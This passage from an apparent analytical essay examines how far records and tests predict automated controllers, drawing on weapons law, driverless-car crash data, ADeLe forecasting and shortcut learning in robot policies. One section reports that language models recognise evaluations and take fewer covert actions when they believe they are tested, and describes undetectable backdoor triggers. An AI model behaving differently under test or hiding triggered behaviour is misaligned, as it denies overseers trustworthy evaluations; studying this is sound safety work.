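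The ICRC thinks probabilities are not always good enough. In its view, the performance of complex swarms can only be forecast as probability distributions tied to expected inputs, and a commander could hardly anticipate the effects of such a weapon well enough to direct or limit them. This part of its argument is weaker than the rest, because where an artillery shell lands is also a matter of probability, and the law doesn't prohibit artillery for that reason. But a gunner chooses the centre of the distribution and knows roughly how wide it is. If someone could show that a swarm's commander can do the same, the objection to probabilities as such would lose much of its force. The better objection is that the swarm's distribution holds only for anticipated inputs, and an enemy will try to supply others.

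The ICRC looks for evidence in a weapon's design as well as its results. A weapon's performance depends on whether the target profile describes a military objective, how accurately the sensor detects it, how reliable the software is, and how accurate the strike is. A learned system that its reviewers cannot understand or predict fails the test, and the ICRC compares using one to "blind firing".

A United Nations group of governmental experts has been negotiating a draft text under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited". States would have to restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and ensure that the system can't significantly change its own mission parameters, for example by learning during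 the mission. The draft mentions evidence such as legal reviews, testing and realistic simulations, but doesn't specify what results would be good enough. The ban applies to use in particular circumstances, so a state could keep a weapon that is predictable in open sea but unpredictable in a city, and use it only at sea.

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants complained early in 2026 that the draft had lost agreed language on predictability, reliability and traceability. The draft included that language again by July. In its August paper, the ICRC welcomed a paragraph requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, along with testing in "realistic and variable" environments. The experts adopted their final report by consensus in September, according to a UN transcript.

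The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a binding rule or a mandate to negotiate one. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), states agreed to work on an instrument for two more years, and the experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable weapons. Activists blamed military powers including Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Existing law still applies, including its ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, but states have not agreed how much prediction it requires.

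The European Union's AI Act (2024) puts more weight on foreseeing what people will do. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, a manager might use software sold for screening job applicants to decide whom to dismiss. For high-risk systems, the developer must estimate the risks of both normal use and such misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined beforehand, and keep collecting data after the sale. The Act therefore accepts probabilities as evidence and gives the developer considerable room to choose the thresholds.

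ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard for road vehicles, deals with harm that occurs when nothing has broken. For example, a car may fail to recognise a white lorry against a bright sky even though its camera works and its software runs as designed. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults, which would include a false sensor reading like the one in the 737 MAX. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by changing the function or restricting its use. They also have to search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

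That search can include test drives, simulation and monitoring after launch. ISO 21448 is unusual in requiring developers to work on hazards that nobody has thought of. Waymo already knew about dark signals and requests for confirmation, but during a city-wide power cut so many came at once that they caused an overload. The standard can require developers to look for such combinations, but no amount of searching can prove that they have found them all. Statistically, test miles can give discouragingly little assurance.

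### Objections to valuing predictability

Prediction is not enough for safety, because a predictable controller can still be dangerous. A land mine explodes when someone steps on it, and few weapons are easier to predict in that sense. The ICRC counts mines as simple autonomous weapons, and it wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people whether or not their effects are predictable. People can still use predictions to decide which controllers to forbid, where to put fences and when to stay away. Someone who knows exactly where the mines are can walk around them. A harmless controller needs little forecasting, but calling it harmless is itself a set prediction, for instance that a toy robot's motor is too weak to hurt anyone.

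Adversaries can also exploit predictability. If thieves know a security robot's timetable, they will come when it is elsewhere, and if pranksters know that a driverless car always stops for people, they can trap it by standing in front of it. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and deception among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than similar machines are in peacetime.

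Part of the answer is to be predictable about some things and not others. Suppose a robot guards two gates and can watch only one at a time. On a fixed timetable, it never catches informed intruders. If it picks a gate at random each time, it catches half of them, however well they know its program. Staff can still rely on it to keep to the path and never exceed walking pace. It chooses at random only between acts that are equally safe for the people who need protection. Randomness doesn't help the car, because pranksters exploit the same behaviour that protects pedestrians. Its designer has to accept some obstruction or deter it in another way.

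Making a system more predictable can also reduce its performance. People often use AI to get results they could not have produced themselves, and a system whose every step they could foresee would be of little use for that. Zhou and colleagues accept this, so they recommend predicting whether the system will succeed rather than each step it will take. They also claim that the more predictable system is preferable if all else is equal, which is hard to dispute. They make the stronger claim that predictability should have priority over performance, but whether it should depends on the stakes.

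One hypothetical driverless car completes 90% of requested journeys, and a forecaster identifies the other 10% in advance, so passengers don't start them. Another completes 99%, but nobody can foresee its failures. If each completed journey is a benefit of 1 and each unforeseen failure is a loss of c, the first car is worth 0.9 per request and the second 0.99 − 0.01c, so the second is better if c is less than 9. Most people should therefore choose the second car if a failure means waiting an hour for a taxi, but the first if it means a serious crash. The rules on weapons and road vehicles deal with failures that can cause serious harm, so it is reasonable for them to give up some performance for predictability.

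The most practical objection is that nobody needs to forecast much if they can watch the controller and stop it when it misbehaves. For slow controllers with an off switch, this often works. A householder who finds the room too hot can turn off the furnace without having foreseen the stuck sensor. But a stop prevents harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to halt < time until harm,

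and if the halted controller is itself safe. The designer has to forecast both of these before relying on the switch.

All three cases tested this approach. Boeing relied on pilots to notice and stop unwanted MCAS movements. The Ethiopian crew seems to have used the cutout switches, as the NTSB describes, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. Flight data suggest that the switches were later back on, and the last automatic push came less than half a minute before the impact. In San Francisco, stopping was the problem. Waiting at a junction is a sensible fallback for one car, but many cars waiting at once can block a street that an ambulance needs. Hugging Face disclosed the 11–13 July break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

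Watching a controller reduces how much people need to predict. An operator who can reliably stop it needs to predict only how quickly harm could develop and what state the controller will be in after it halts, rather than every action. Under the UN experts' draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in good time and adequately anticipate its effects. A missile that hits its target seconds after selecting it leaves little time for deactivation, so safety depends almost entirely on anticipating its effects.

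## How far does a record of past behaviour take a forecaster?

When a controller's future circumstances resemble its past ones, a forecaster can predict its behaviour well from its record alone. Up to June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles. If they drive another 50 million miles in the same cities, a forecaster should expect about 34 more. If crashes are independent and the rate stays steady, the forecaster can also calculate that the count should fall between about 22 and 45 in roughly 19 such periods out of 20. None of this requires knowing how the software steers or why the earlier crashes happened.

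The forecast holds only if the streets, the traffic and the software stay much the same. It also covers only a total, so a passenger can't use it to work out which rides will end badly.

### From a clean record to a failure rate

Suppose a controller has never failed. Its observed failure rate is zero, but its true rate may not be. If it fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians look for the p that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

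(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the controller's failure rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but if it were above 1 in 1,000, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials. Whether the bound is reassuring depends on how often people will use the controller. At a million uses a day, a failure rate just under the bound would mean almost 1,000 failures a day.

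The trials also have to be independent. If a tester runs each of 30 scenarios 100 times on a deterministic controller, the repeats add no information, so the tester has 30 trials rather than 3,000, and the bound rises to about 10%. After a software update, the old version's clean trials count for the new one only if the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

Showing that a failure is very rare takes a very long record. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

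Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered systems that may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this standard would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 342 years.

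Butler and Finelli also rejected the usual shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of a program and relying on them not to fail together. Suppose three versions each fail once in 1,000 hours. If their failures are independent, all three fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. If just one in a thousand of the first version's failures comes from a case that makes all three fail, the combined system fails once in a million hours, a thousand times as often. Ruling this out would take about as much testing as the shortcut was meant to save.

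### What the driverless fleets have shown

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, just short of RAND's 275 million. This doesn't settle RAND's question, because the 275 million miles have to be free of deaths, and a single death would raise the distance to about 435 million. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average American driver would have about three deaths on average in 271 million miles, so one or two deaths wouldn't distinguish it from a much safer fleet. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately.

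Waymo's record is much more informative about injuries, because they are common enough to count. The company estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the same distance, while its cars had about 180, or 82% fewer. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures are about 58 and 3. The advantage varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an estimated 404 for human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with an estimated 169.

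These comparisons depend heavily on the estimate for human drivers. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, although its own rates in the two cities are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. Most of the difference comes from the human benchmarks, which are 6.71 and 2.49. Waymo also raises the human figures to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without that correction, the overall reduction would still be about 74%.

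An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. It covered about 50 million driverless miles. Counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police, Waymo's cars had 1.28 per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* adds that the overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could do this calculation only for Waymo, because other companies don't have to publish their driverless mileage.

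All this is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the city streets where they operate. It is weaker evidence about other roads. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, so predicting freeway crashes requires a different record. A forecaster also couldn't have predicted from a low injury rate that a power cut would leave cars waiting in the road.

### Predicting success one task at a time

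A forecaster who relies on an average makes the same forecast for every task. For language models, a forecaster can do better by describing what each task demands. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, using a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). Some of them also worked on *Predictable artificial intelligence*.

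ADeLe rates each question on 18 scales from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and working out what other people believe, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two are atypicality (how unusual the question is) and volume. Atypicality matters because a model may have memorised the answer to a common question. Volume matters because errors accumulate. A model that gets 98% of simple sums right will complete a set of ten without a mistake only 82% of the time. Each question also has a separate score for how hard the answer is to guess. A language model assigns the ratings by following written rubrics, and the researchers checked a sample against human judgements.

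They rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and ran 15 language models on all of them. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands on those scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the second demand exceeds its ability on that scale. For the actual forecasts, they trained a separate statistical predictor for each model to turn the nineteen numbers into a probability of success.

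They scored the predictors by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does giving every question the model's average. A perfect ranking scores 1. The team compared the demand levels with two methods that work directly from the text of the question. They tested each method on new questions from familiar tasks, then on tasks they had left out of the training data, and finally on whole benchmarks they had left out:

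| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Full text, read by a retrained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Averaged numerical codes for the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

These averages give more weight to the stronger models. The retrained language model does as well as the demand levels on familiar tasks, but its performance drops more on unfamiliar ones. The word codes do slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, presumably because the predictor had learned which words went with success in the old ones. The demand-based probabilities are also close to the actual success rates, with an average gap of about 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks.

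The result for new benchmarks is impressive, but the new questions were only partly unfamiliar. Their wording and subject matter were new, while their demands lay on the same scales and mostly within the range of the training questions. ADeLe succeeds by describing questions in a way that makes new ones resemble old ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the remaining loss to combinations of demands that the training questions didn't cover. They expect broader coverage to recover it, but haven't yet shown that it would.

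The loss was also greater for the models that reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for the older GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. One likely cause is that there were too few questions hard enough for the stronger models to get wrong. The questions also include few tasks in which a model acts, observes the result and acts again, so the figures are a poor guide to forecasts about AI agents.

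Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a web article about the method, claims an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks. The closest figure in the 2025 paper is GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which measures ranking rather than accuracy and applies to familiar tasks. A forecaster who always predicted that GPT-4o would succeed would have been right 71% of the time but scored only 0.5 on AUROC. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) applies the demand levels to a related problem, predicting the risk of a bad answer before the model produces it.

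Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a forecaster a range with a guarantee instead of a single estimate, and it works with almost any forecasting method. Suppose a program predicts a car's stopping distance, and its predictions have been compared with 99 real stops that weren't used to build it. Sort the 99 errors by size and take the 95th, say 2 metres. If the next stop is of the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than 2 metres. "The predicted distance, plus or minus 2 metres" is therefore a set prediction that holds at least 95% of the time, even if the program is poor (a poor program gets a wider range). The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the old and new cases is equally probable, and this assumption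 fails on the first icy morning. The guarantee is also an average over all stops, so if a tenth of the stops are on wet roads, the range could hold for every dry stop and only half of the wet ones.

Forecasts of success also leave out how a controller succeeds. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) describes a comparison of controllers for simulated walking robots. Some had learned to use their sensors, and others repeated a fixed rhythm without sensing anything. The two kinds got similar scores on the usual benchmarks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse while the fixed rhythm kept working, a difference nobody could have predicted from the scores.

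### Triggers too rare for the tests

A controller may behave well except on a few inputs that trigger something harmful. Suppose the trigger occurs once in 100,000 uses, and a tester runs 10,000 tests that are typical of real use. The chance of seeing the trigger at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

so about nine testers in ten would report a clean record. If people then use the controller ten million times, the trigger will occur about 100 times.

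After 10,000 clean tests, the rule of three correctly puts the failure rate below 3 in 10,000. The true rate is thirty times lower than that, but there will be a thousand times as many uses as tests, so a clean test record doesn't mean there will be no failures in use. To have a 95% chance of seeing this trigger, the tester would need about 300,000 tests.

The rule does fail if the trigger is more common in use than in testing. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a car whose tests include very little snow and whose owner lives somewhere snowy. Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, δ the share of inputs in real use that contain it, and m the number of tests. L is how much more harm the controller does on triggered inputs than on others, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimating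 the risk in use from the tests, there is a case in which the average error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The proof compares a safe controller with an unsafe one that behaves identically unless it meets the trigger. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of the tests contains the trigger, and the tester sees the same results from both. Their true risks differ by δL, so whatever number the tester reports will be wrong by at least half of that for one of them. (The rest of the factor of 4 comes from averaging over the two controllers.)

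If a trigger appears in one test input out of 100,000 but in half of all real uses, and always causes harm, the error after 10,000 tests is at least 0.5/4 × 0.905, or about 0.11. This is large, given that the true risk is either 0 or 0.5.

Choosing tests cleverly can help if the trigger has some pattern, since a tester who thinks of snow can test the controller in it. Srivastava shows that it doesn't help in the worst case, where the triggers are scattered over the possible inputs with no pattern. He also describes a cryptographic trigger that anyone with a secret key can produce but that no tester without the key could find in a realistic time. Both constructions are designed to defeat testers, and Srivastava says they don't show that ordinary trained models have such triggers. The problem in the snow example, however, can arise without a malicious designer, simply because the tester and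 the owner live in different climates.

Srivastava argues that testers can avoid the problem by examining a model's internals with a probe that detects whether the trigger is active. His theorem for this case is less convincing, because it assumes the tester also has a sample of inputs from real use, which is mainly what the tester lacked. With such a sample, a tester who can measure the harm in each output hardly needs the probe. By a standard bound, about 740 randomly chosen real uses are enough to estimate the average harm to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Srivastava's formula requires about 62,000 samples to do the same with a fairly good probe.

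### Controllers that recognise a test

A controller that can detect tests may behave one way in nearly all of them and another way in nearly all ordinary use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars like this. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised an official emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. During a test the emission controls worked fully. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would never have revealed this. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

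Volkswagen's engineers wrote that rule on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In the 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models and people both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on transcripts of chats.

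Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied this with OpenAI by looking for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. After special training, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 0.4% of test cases, down from 13%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers manipulated this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested and more if they didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests. Both studies used models that have since been replaced, and newer ones may well be better at noticing when they are being tested.

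Even an agent that sometimes fails to recognise tests can have a badly distorted record. Suppose an agent recognises 95% of tests and always behaves well in those. In the other tests and in all real use, it doesn't think it is being tested and misbehaves 1% of the time. In 10,000 tests it fails to recognise 500 and misbehaves in about 5, so the tester reports a rate of 0.05%, a twentieth of the rate in real use. With 100,000 tests, the tester would see about 50 failures and report the same 0.05% with more confidence.

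## Why does correlation mislead when the input is new?

Even if a controller can't recognise tests, a long and accurate record of its behaviour can mislead a forecaster. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A record shows only which inputs and actions went together under past conditions.
2. More than one mechanism could have produced the same record.
3. These mechanisms lead to different actions for at least one new input.
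4. Therefore the record alone does not tell a forecaster which action will follow that input, or whether it will do harm.

### Rules that fit the same record

In DeepMind's T-shaped maze, the pill was on the left when the floor was sand and on the right when it was grass. A simple rule for the maze assigns a turn to each of the four pairings of floor and pill. There are 16 such rules, and a perfect record on the two familiar pairings eliminates 12 of them. Four remain:

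| Rule | Sand, pill left | Grass, pill right | Sand, pill right | Grass, pill left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the pill | left | right | right | left |
| Follow the floor | left | right | left | right |
| Go left if the pairing is unfamiliar | left | right | left | left |
| Go right if the pairing is unfamiliar | left | right | right | right |

Another million runs on the familiar pairings would not eliminate any of the four rules. Each pairing missing from the record doubles the number of rules that fit. If a controller has twenty yes-or-no inputs and its record lacks only ten of the million or so combinations, 1,024 rules still fit.

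With measured quantities, the number of rules can be infinite. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on robots that learn from human demonstrations, describes a robot that should reach for a cup but may work out the cup's position from a nearby bowl. Suppose the bowl was 10 cm to the right of the cup in every demonstration. The robot's hand might then go to

w × (cup's position) + (1 − w) × (bowl's position − 10 cm)

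and every value of w fits the demonstrations perfectly. If someone slides the bowl another 20 cm to the right, the hand misses the cup by 20(1 − w) cm. That is nothing if w is 1 and the full 20 cm if w is 0, and the demonstrations contain no information about w.

The third premise is true of any two different rules, since rules that agree on every input are the same rule. It matters in practice only if the controller eventually receives an input on which they disagree. A forecaster could choose between the rules by assuming, for example, that the simplest one is right, but the record doesn't support that assumption, and in the maze "go to the pill" is no simpler than "follow the floor". Knowing which mazes the agent trained in would help more, but that is knowledge of how the rule came about, which a longer record of the agent's behaviour does not provide.

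### Moving the pill

Déletang and colleagues compared two agents in this maze. Agent A had trained only on the two familiar pairings, and agent B on all four. For each run, the researchers picked one of the familiar pairings at random, then decided at random whether to move the pill to the other arm without changing the floor. They estimated these probabilities from 1,000 runs:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
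|---|---|---|
| Turns left when the pill is seen on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Turns right when the pill is seen on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Turns left when someone puts the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Turns right when someone puts the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |

To an onlooker, the agents are almost indistinguishable. Once the researchers moved the pill independently of the floor, agent A found it only about half the time. When they set the floor instead, agent A's turns followed the floor with probabilities of 0.996 and 0.987, while agent B's were close to an even split. (A figure of 0.996 is compatible with no mistakes at all. The method in effect adds one imaginary run of each outcome, so 250 correct turns out of 250 would give 251/252.)

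The first and third rows of the table come from two formulas that differ only in their last term. Both add up over the two floors, f:

P(left | pill left) = Σ P(left | f, pill left) × P(f | pill left)

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | f, pill left) × P(f)

The second is called the adjustment formula. In the familiar mazes, a pill on the left means the floor is sand, so the first formula gives sand a weight of 1 and grass a weight of 0. If someone places the pill regardless of the floor, its position carries no information about the floor, so the second formula weights each floor by its overall frequency, which is one half. For an agent that always turns left on sand and right on grass, the first formula gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the second gives 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. For an agent that goes to the pill, both give 1.

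Adjusting for the floor is enough because the designer's choice of maze could affect the agent's turn only through the floor and the pill. With the floor fixed, any remaining link between the pill and the turn must be the pill's own effect.

The formula isn't enough for someone who has only watched the familiar mazes. It requires q, the probability that the agent turns left on grass with the pill on the left, and that pairing never occurred in those mazes. In the first formula, q has a weight of zero, so its value doesn't affect the answer. In the second, the answer is 0.5 + 0.5q, which could be anything from 0.5 to 1. Agents A and B turned out to be near opposite ends of this range.

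If even one maze in a hundred had broken the pattern, an observer could have estimated q by watching enough mazes, without intervening. Observation can therefore sometimes answer a causal question, if the record includes every relevant combination and the forecaster knows which factor to adjust for. The second condition may be harder to meet. Déletang and colleagues point out that moving the pill can show that an agent isn't following it, but finding out what the agent follows instead can take much more work.

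### Shortcuts in driving and robotics

Machine-learning researchers call a rule like agent A's a shortcut. It relies on a correlation in the training data that is easier to learn than the intended rule, and it fails when that correlation no longer holds.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, described a shortcut that arises when a system learns by copying an expert. Suppose a neural network learns to drive from recordings of a human driver, and its camera can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking a moment later, so "brake if the light is on" predicts the driver's actions very well. But the light comes on only after someone has started to brake. A car that followed this rule would never start to brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard is hidden, the network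 has to learn from the road, and it drives better with less information. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) notes that researchers also call this the latching problem, because the copy latches on to what it has just been doing.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea in Atari games by printing the player's previous action as a small number on the screen. In *Pong*, a network trained with the number predicted an expert's moves in unseen demonstrations better than one trained without it, but scored lower when it played. They also reported other researchers' earlier experiment with driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's recent path had a lower prediction error on unseen demonstrations than one without it (0.834 against 0.989). When the networks drove, the one with the path covered about half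 the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the number of collisions varied widely.

Of these drivers, the one with the lower prediction error drove worse. The unseen demonstrations were new recordings, but the expert was still driving in all of them. When the network takes over, its actions, rather than the expert's, determine the car's recent path, so a mechanism has changed even if each picture of the road looks familiar.

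These were small networks by current standards, but later systems have the same weakness. Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings that different groups made separately. In a simulator, three models trained on it were told to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke instead, a task from another part of the collection.

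Merging the recordings can create such a correlation without anyone intending it. If each laboratory films its own tasks from its own camera positions, the camera position reveals the laboratory and so narrows down the task. For two laboratories with no tasks or camera positions in common, Xing and colleagues measure the strength of this link, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

4/(C + 4)

where C is the total variety of tasks and camera positions within the laboratories, in bits. If each laboratory has one task and one camera position, C is 0 and the camera gives the task away completely. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common camera positions, in every combination, C is 8 and the link falls to a third. More recordings of the same kind don't change C, so they don't weaken the link.

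The researchers also trained π0, a widely studied model from Physical Intelligence, on recordings of a real robot arm following one instruction, filmed from one viewpoint, and a second instruction, filmed from another. When they swapped the viewpoints, the model succeeded in 20% of trials. After they added recordings of a third object filmed from both viewpoints, it succeeded in 75%, although the training data still didn't include the swapped pairings.

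Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, ran tests with the same structure as the maze. In a simulator, a robot had to put a cube on its left or right according to the instruction. Every training example with a "left" instruction had a brown background, and every "right" example had a white one. On a real robot, the task was to place a cup, and the misleading cues were the cup's colour and a blue towel in the background. The researchers then crossed the cues and instructions:

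| Test | Model | Success, familiar pairings | Success, crossed pairings | Tried the wrong task, crossed pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cube | π0 | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Simulated cube | π0.5 | 97% | 0% | 100% |
| Simulated cube | SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| Real cup | SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Real cup | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

On familiar pairings, π0.5 and SmolVLA look equally good. With a new pairing, π0.5 always went for the wrong side, while SmolVLA usually failed without trying the wrong task. These failures pose different hazards to someone standing beside the arm, but success rates on familiar pairings don't distinguish them. The two models in the cup test learned from the same demonstrations and differ only in the pretrained vision-language model inside them, so even a full list of the training data would not be enough to predict the difference.

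The cup results come from one trained copy of each model and 40 crossed trials, and the researchers deliberately made the cues match the instructions perfectly. The experiments therefore don't show how often shortcuts occur in robots trained on broader data, and they didn't include the newer π0.7. A different training method raised success on the crossed cup trials to 92.5% for SmolVLA and 100% for SmolVLA-V1. Success on familiar pairings was 97.5% for both, slightly lower than before, so an onlooker who saw only those trials wouldn't have noticed the improvement.

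### Causes that leave no correlation

A shortcut exploits a correlation between things that don't cause each other. A closed loop can produce the opposite, a strong causal link with no correlation. Kennaway simulated a controller that obeys two equations:

dO/dt = k(R − P)

P = O + D

P is the quantity the controller senses, R is the target for P, O is the controller's output, and D is the disturbance, which the controller never senses. In the first equation, the output rises while P is below the target and falls while P is above it, and it changes faster when the gap is larger. For a heater, D would be the temperature of the room without heating, and O would be the number of degrees the heater adds.

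Kennaway set R to 0 and k to 100, so that the controller corrected an error in about a hundredth of a second, and let D drift at random on a scale of about a second. A run of 1,000 seconds produced these correlations:

| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and sensed quantity | yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and sensed quantity | yes | 0.043 |
| Output and disturbance | no | −0.999 |

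An analyst who treated high correlations as causal links would conclude that the controller responds directly to the disturbance and that the sensed quantity is irrelevant.

The algebra shows why. With R at 0, the first equation becomes P = −(1/k) dO/dt, so P is proportional to the rate at which the output changes. Multiplying by O and averaging over a run of length T gives

average of O × P = −(1/k) × (O(T)² − O(0)²) / 2T

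because O × dO/dt is the rate of change of O²/2. The output stays within limits, so the top of the fraction can't keep growing, and the average shrinks towards zero as T increases. The average of P also shrinks to zero, so the correlation between O and P disappears. Collecting more data only brings it closer to zero.

The other two correlations depend on how good the control is. Let r be the standard deviation of P divided by that of D, so that a good controller has a small r. Since D = P − O, and O and P don't correlate,

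correlation of P and D = r

correlation of O and D = −√(1 − r²)

In Kennaway's run, D varied 23.2 times as much as P, so r was 0.043. The formulas give 0.043 and −0.999, which match the simulation. For a poor controller with an r of 0.5, they would give 0.5 and −0.87, and an onlooker would at least see that D affects P. Better control weakens this evidence, because a controller is meant to stop P from responding to D.

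An observer can still see the link between O and P by sampling the loop very often and comparing P with the rate of change of O. A log with one entry every few seconds is too coarse for that. Measuring the disturbance, D, as well helps only if the measurement is nearly complete. P equals O + D, but when Kennaway left a tenth of D's variance unmeasured, the correlation between P and O plus the measured part of D fell from 1 to 0.132.

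Engineers often build models of machines by fitting equations to logged data. In *Identifying Causal Structure in Dynamical Systems*, Baumann, Solowjow and colleagues (2020) warn that such models usually contain links that don't exist in the machine, and that these false links can cause catastrophic errors outside the range of the data. They recommend experimenting on the machine's inputs to find the real links.

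### A heater with a stuck sensor

Suppose an electric heater keeps a room at 65°F. Each kilowatt makes the room 5 degrees warmer than the air outside, and the heater can supply at most 10 kW. For every degree that the sensor reads below 65, the controller raises the output by half a kilowatt per hour, and it lowers the output at the same rate for readings above 65. The winter's log looks like this:

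| Outdoor temperature | Sensor reading | Heater output |
|---|---|---|
| 50°F | about 65°F | 3 kW |
| 40°F | about 65°F | 5 kW |
| 30°F | about 65°F | 7 kW |

A forecaster who fits a formula to the log will find that the output is (65 − outdoor temperature)/5 kW, and this formula works well all winter. The sensor reading strays from 65 by up to about a degree when the weather changes, but it doesn't correlate with the output, for the reason Kennaway's loop illustrates, so the forecaster will leave the reading out of the formula.

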